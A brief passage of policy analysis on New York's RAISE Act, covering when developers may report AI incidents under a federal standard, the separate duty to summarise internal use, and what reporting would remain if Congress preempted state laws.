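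Under RAISE, New York's regulator may let developers report incidents under an equivalent or stricter federal standard instead of the state's own. This option does not cover summaries of internal use, which developers would still have to provide unless Congress or a court removed the requirement. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the developer in the five-month example might have to report on its agent only in Europe, and only if using the agent there counted as placing it on the market.
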